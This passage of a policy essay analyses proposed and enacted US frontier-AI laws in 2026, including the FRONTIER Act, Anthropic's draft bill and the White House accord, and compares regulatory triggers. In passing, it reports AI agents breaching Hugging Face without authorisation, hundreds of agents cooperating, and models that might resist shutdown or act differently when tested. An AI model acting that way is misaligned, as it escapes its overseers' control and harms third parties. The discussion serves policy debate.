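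The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, depends more heavily on how it defines superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. If meeting any one of these criteria were enough, the ban would probably cover models already in use. If a model had to meet all of them, officials would need a reliable test of whether it resists shutdown, and a model might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists.

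Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act is more modest. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and the secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Such a rule does not prescribe a design, so the best argument for waiting does not apply to it. However, a shutdown would not undo a breach, and it would help only if someone realized in time that it was needed.

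### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) introduced on 23 July 2026. It developed from a June draft that put its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026).

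The new version keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but sorts developers by both revenue and spending on AI, measured over three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan defines "large" developers as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, and "very large" ones as those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. Large developers would need a yearly audit, and very large ones would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess their safeguards continuously.

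The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make "loss of control" of a model a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would very probably have qualified. The bill's definitions do not explain the phrase, whereas the EU's code of practice at least describes what it means. If a programming agent deletes a folder that its user told it to leave alone, the developer has arguably lost control of it for a moment. A reading broad enough to include such cases could produce thousands of trivial reports, while a narrow one could miss an agent that attacked another system while still responding to some instructions.

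The bill's safety standard is also weaker than it sounds. Assessors would check whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking probability and size into account. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year and could cause a disaster costing $50 billion. Taken as simple arithmetic, the risk would outweigh the benefits only if the yearly probability of disaster exceeded

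20 ÷ 50 = 40%

No regulator would let an airline operate on those terms. An assessor could give deaths extra weight, but the definition doesn't require it.

The bill's most important power is an emergency order that would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. An outside assessor who finds an imminent risk would have up to 72 hours to refer it to the secretary, which is a long time compared with the July breach.

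The emergency provision would also limit the government, because it would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on these grounds. The government has already acted without such a procedure. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

### Anthropic's draft and the White House accord

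In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own bill among lawmakers. The bill would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain a security programme. According to The Straits Times, the government could block a model's release or use only if a judge approved and a disaster was imminent. The draft sets the same thresholds for casualties and damage as SB 53.

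The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is whether a court reviews the order before or after it takes effect. Prior approval protects a company from an official who wants to punish it or help a competitor, and Anthropic has an obvious reason to care about that. Judges can also act within hours, as they do with search warrants. But few judges could assess a claim that a model is about to cause a catastrophe, and the government might delay applying for approval until its evidence was strong. A workable compromise would let officials impose a restriction for a few days and require a judge's approval to extend it.

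The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. An executive order in June set up voluntary cybersecurity reviews for advanced AI, according to Roll Call (2026). On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), by the Associated Press, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. It may still help regulators later, because a company that already has an outside auditor will find it harder to claim that it cannot meet an audit requirement.

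| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force, with the first yearly state reports due by or from 1 January 2027 |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | Signed, in effect from 1 January 2027 |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | Not passed, and Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | No lawmaker appears to have introduced it |
| White House accord | Signed, but voluntary |

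Bills that Congress has not passed expire when its term ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, though Trump can still veto what they pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan's revision would add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety and innovation, which plans to help write bills and respond to incidents.

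### Comparing the triggers

These laws and bills rely on several different measurable facts, each with its own weaknesses.

| Trigger | Who can measure it | When | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | The developer, and an auditor with chip and power records | Before training starts | Misses smaller models that become just as capable |
| Revenue or spending | An accountant | After the year or period ends | Misses a rich laboratory that sells nothing |
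| Test results | The developer or outside testers | Once a model is partly trained | Good tests for the worst risks don't exist yet |
| Expected harm | Nobody precisely | Any time, as an estimate | Estimates can be wrong by a factor of a hundred |
| Degree of autonomy | Whoever has the agent's logs | Only while people use it | Changes with a setting, and may be high where little is at stake |

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year and consider whether developers can apply them early, whether they are simple and whether outsiders can check them. Computing power fits these criteria better than autonomy, which does badly on all three. A developer cannot know before training how much its customers will let an agent do, the amount of autonomy may differ from one action to the next, and the evidence is in logs that belong to someone else.

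But these criteria concern how easy a law is to apply, not how dangerous a model is. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed with the same computing threshold. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one and approach its abilities for much less money. Nor does training compute depend on how many copies of a model run at once, and the July breach was alarming partly because hundreds of agents cooperated.

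This problem is worse when officials cannot lower the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the computing threshold but not lower it, although that official would have to consider advances in efficiency, which are a reason to lower it. The drafters presumably wanted to protect smaller companies from new burdens, but as methods improve, Congress would have to pass another law each time it wanted to cover a more efficient model.

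A company's revenue shows whether it can afford lawyers, testers and auditors, but has nothing to do with how dangerous its models are. Spending is a better sign of serious AI development, and the FRONTIER Act rightly adds it, but the bill requires both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory that spent $3 billion in three years and earned $20 million would still have to report incidents, but it would avoid the framework and the audit under either SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. There is no good reason to treat such a laboratory as small, so it would be better to make high spending sufficient by itself.

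Test results come closest to what legislators want to know, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that evaluation methods, measures of loss of control and self-improvement, and a supply of certified assessors did not yet exist. Testing also carries risks, since the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. For now, test results are more useful for deciding what safeguards a covered model needs than for deciding which companies the law covers.

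A law about catastrophes has to refer to expected harm somewhere, but expected harm is a poor trigger for its rules. The company estimating it has a reason to keep the estimate low, and waiting for actual harm means acting after the disaster. Legislators can rely less on such estimates by requiring reports of observable events, such as an agent entering a system that its developer had not authorised it to enter. That would regulate autonomy in practice, with a single act as the trigger rather than a general level of autonomy. It would also have covered the 2026 breaches, however little damage they caused.

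### The dispute over new powers

Support for stronger laws has grown since the incidents. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Wiener, whom San Francisco voters elected to Congress in November, said the narrower law had been a mistake. He has a point about this case, because SB 1047 would have required developers to report when a model acted autonomously, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It would also have required them to be able to shut their models down. It is less clear that the bill would have prevented the breach, since OpenAI already had strong reasons to keep its agents contained.

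Others favor a federal law but object to parts of the current proposals. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes the bill for overriding state protections and for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that if Congress cancels state laws at once but the new tests and assessors take years to develop, there could be a period with hardly any working rules. Trahan's outline of 19 November would reduce this danger by letting state laws with stronger protections survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

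Others worry more about who writes the rules than about how strong they are. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company proposed monitoring models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face breach fairly closely, but it might not cover an agent that destroyed another company's data without exposing it, or one that evaded OpenAI's own controls without affecting anyone else. Legislators should listen to developers, who know best what went wrong, but a company will naturally define the problem as the one it has already begun to fix.

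The White House gave companies even more influence over its own framework for overseeing powerful models. Selected companies saw and suggested changes to a draft that the public did not see. The final version had no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Outsiders can at least criticize Anthropic's bill. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which suggests that Anthropic wants real rules, though not the strictest ones proposed. A large company can also benefit from duties that a smaller rival can't afford, though the revenue thresholds limit that advantage for now.

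Opponents of new rules argue mainly that state laws will slow the industry down and contradict one another. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Based on the group's own assumptions, most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The complaint about conflicting rules is reasonable for AI law in general, since the group counted 131 AI laws enacted by states in 2025. It is weak for frontier models, because three states have copied nearly the same text and differ mainly on how quickly incidents must be reported.

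Trump has gone further and dismissed calls to slow AI development as "negative forces". His administration also helped defeat Utah's version of SB 53, proposed by Republican Doug Fiefia. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to it. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter opposing a federal freeze on state AI laws.
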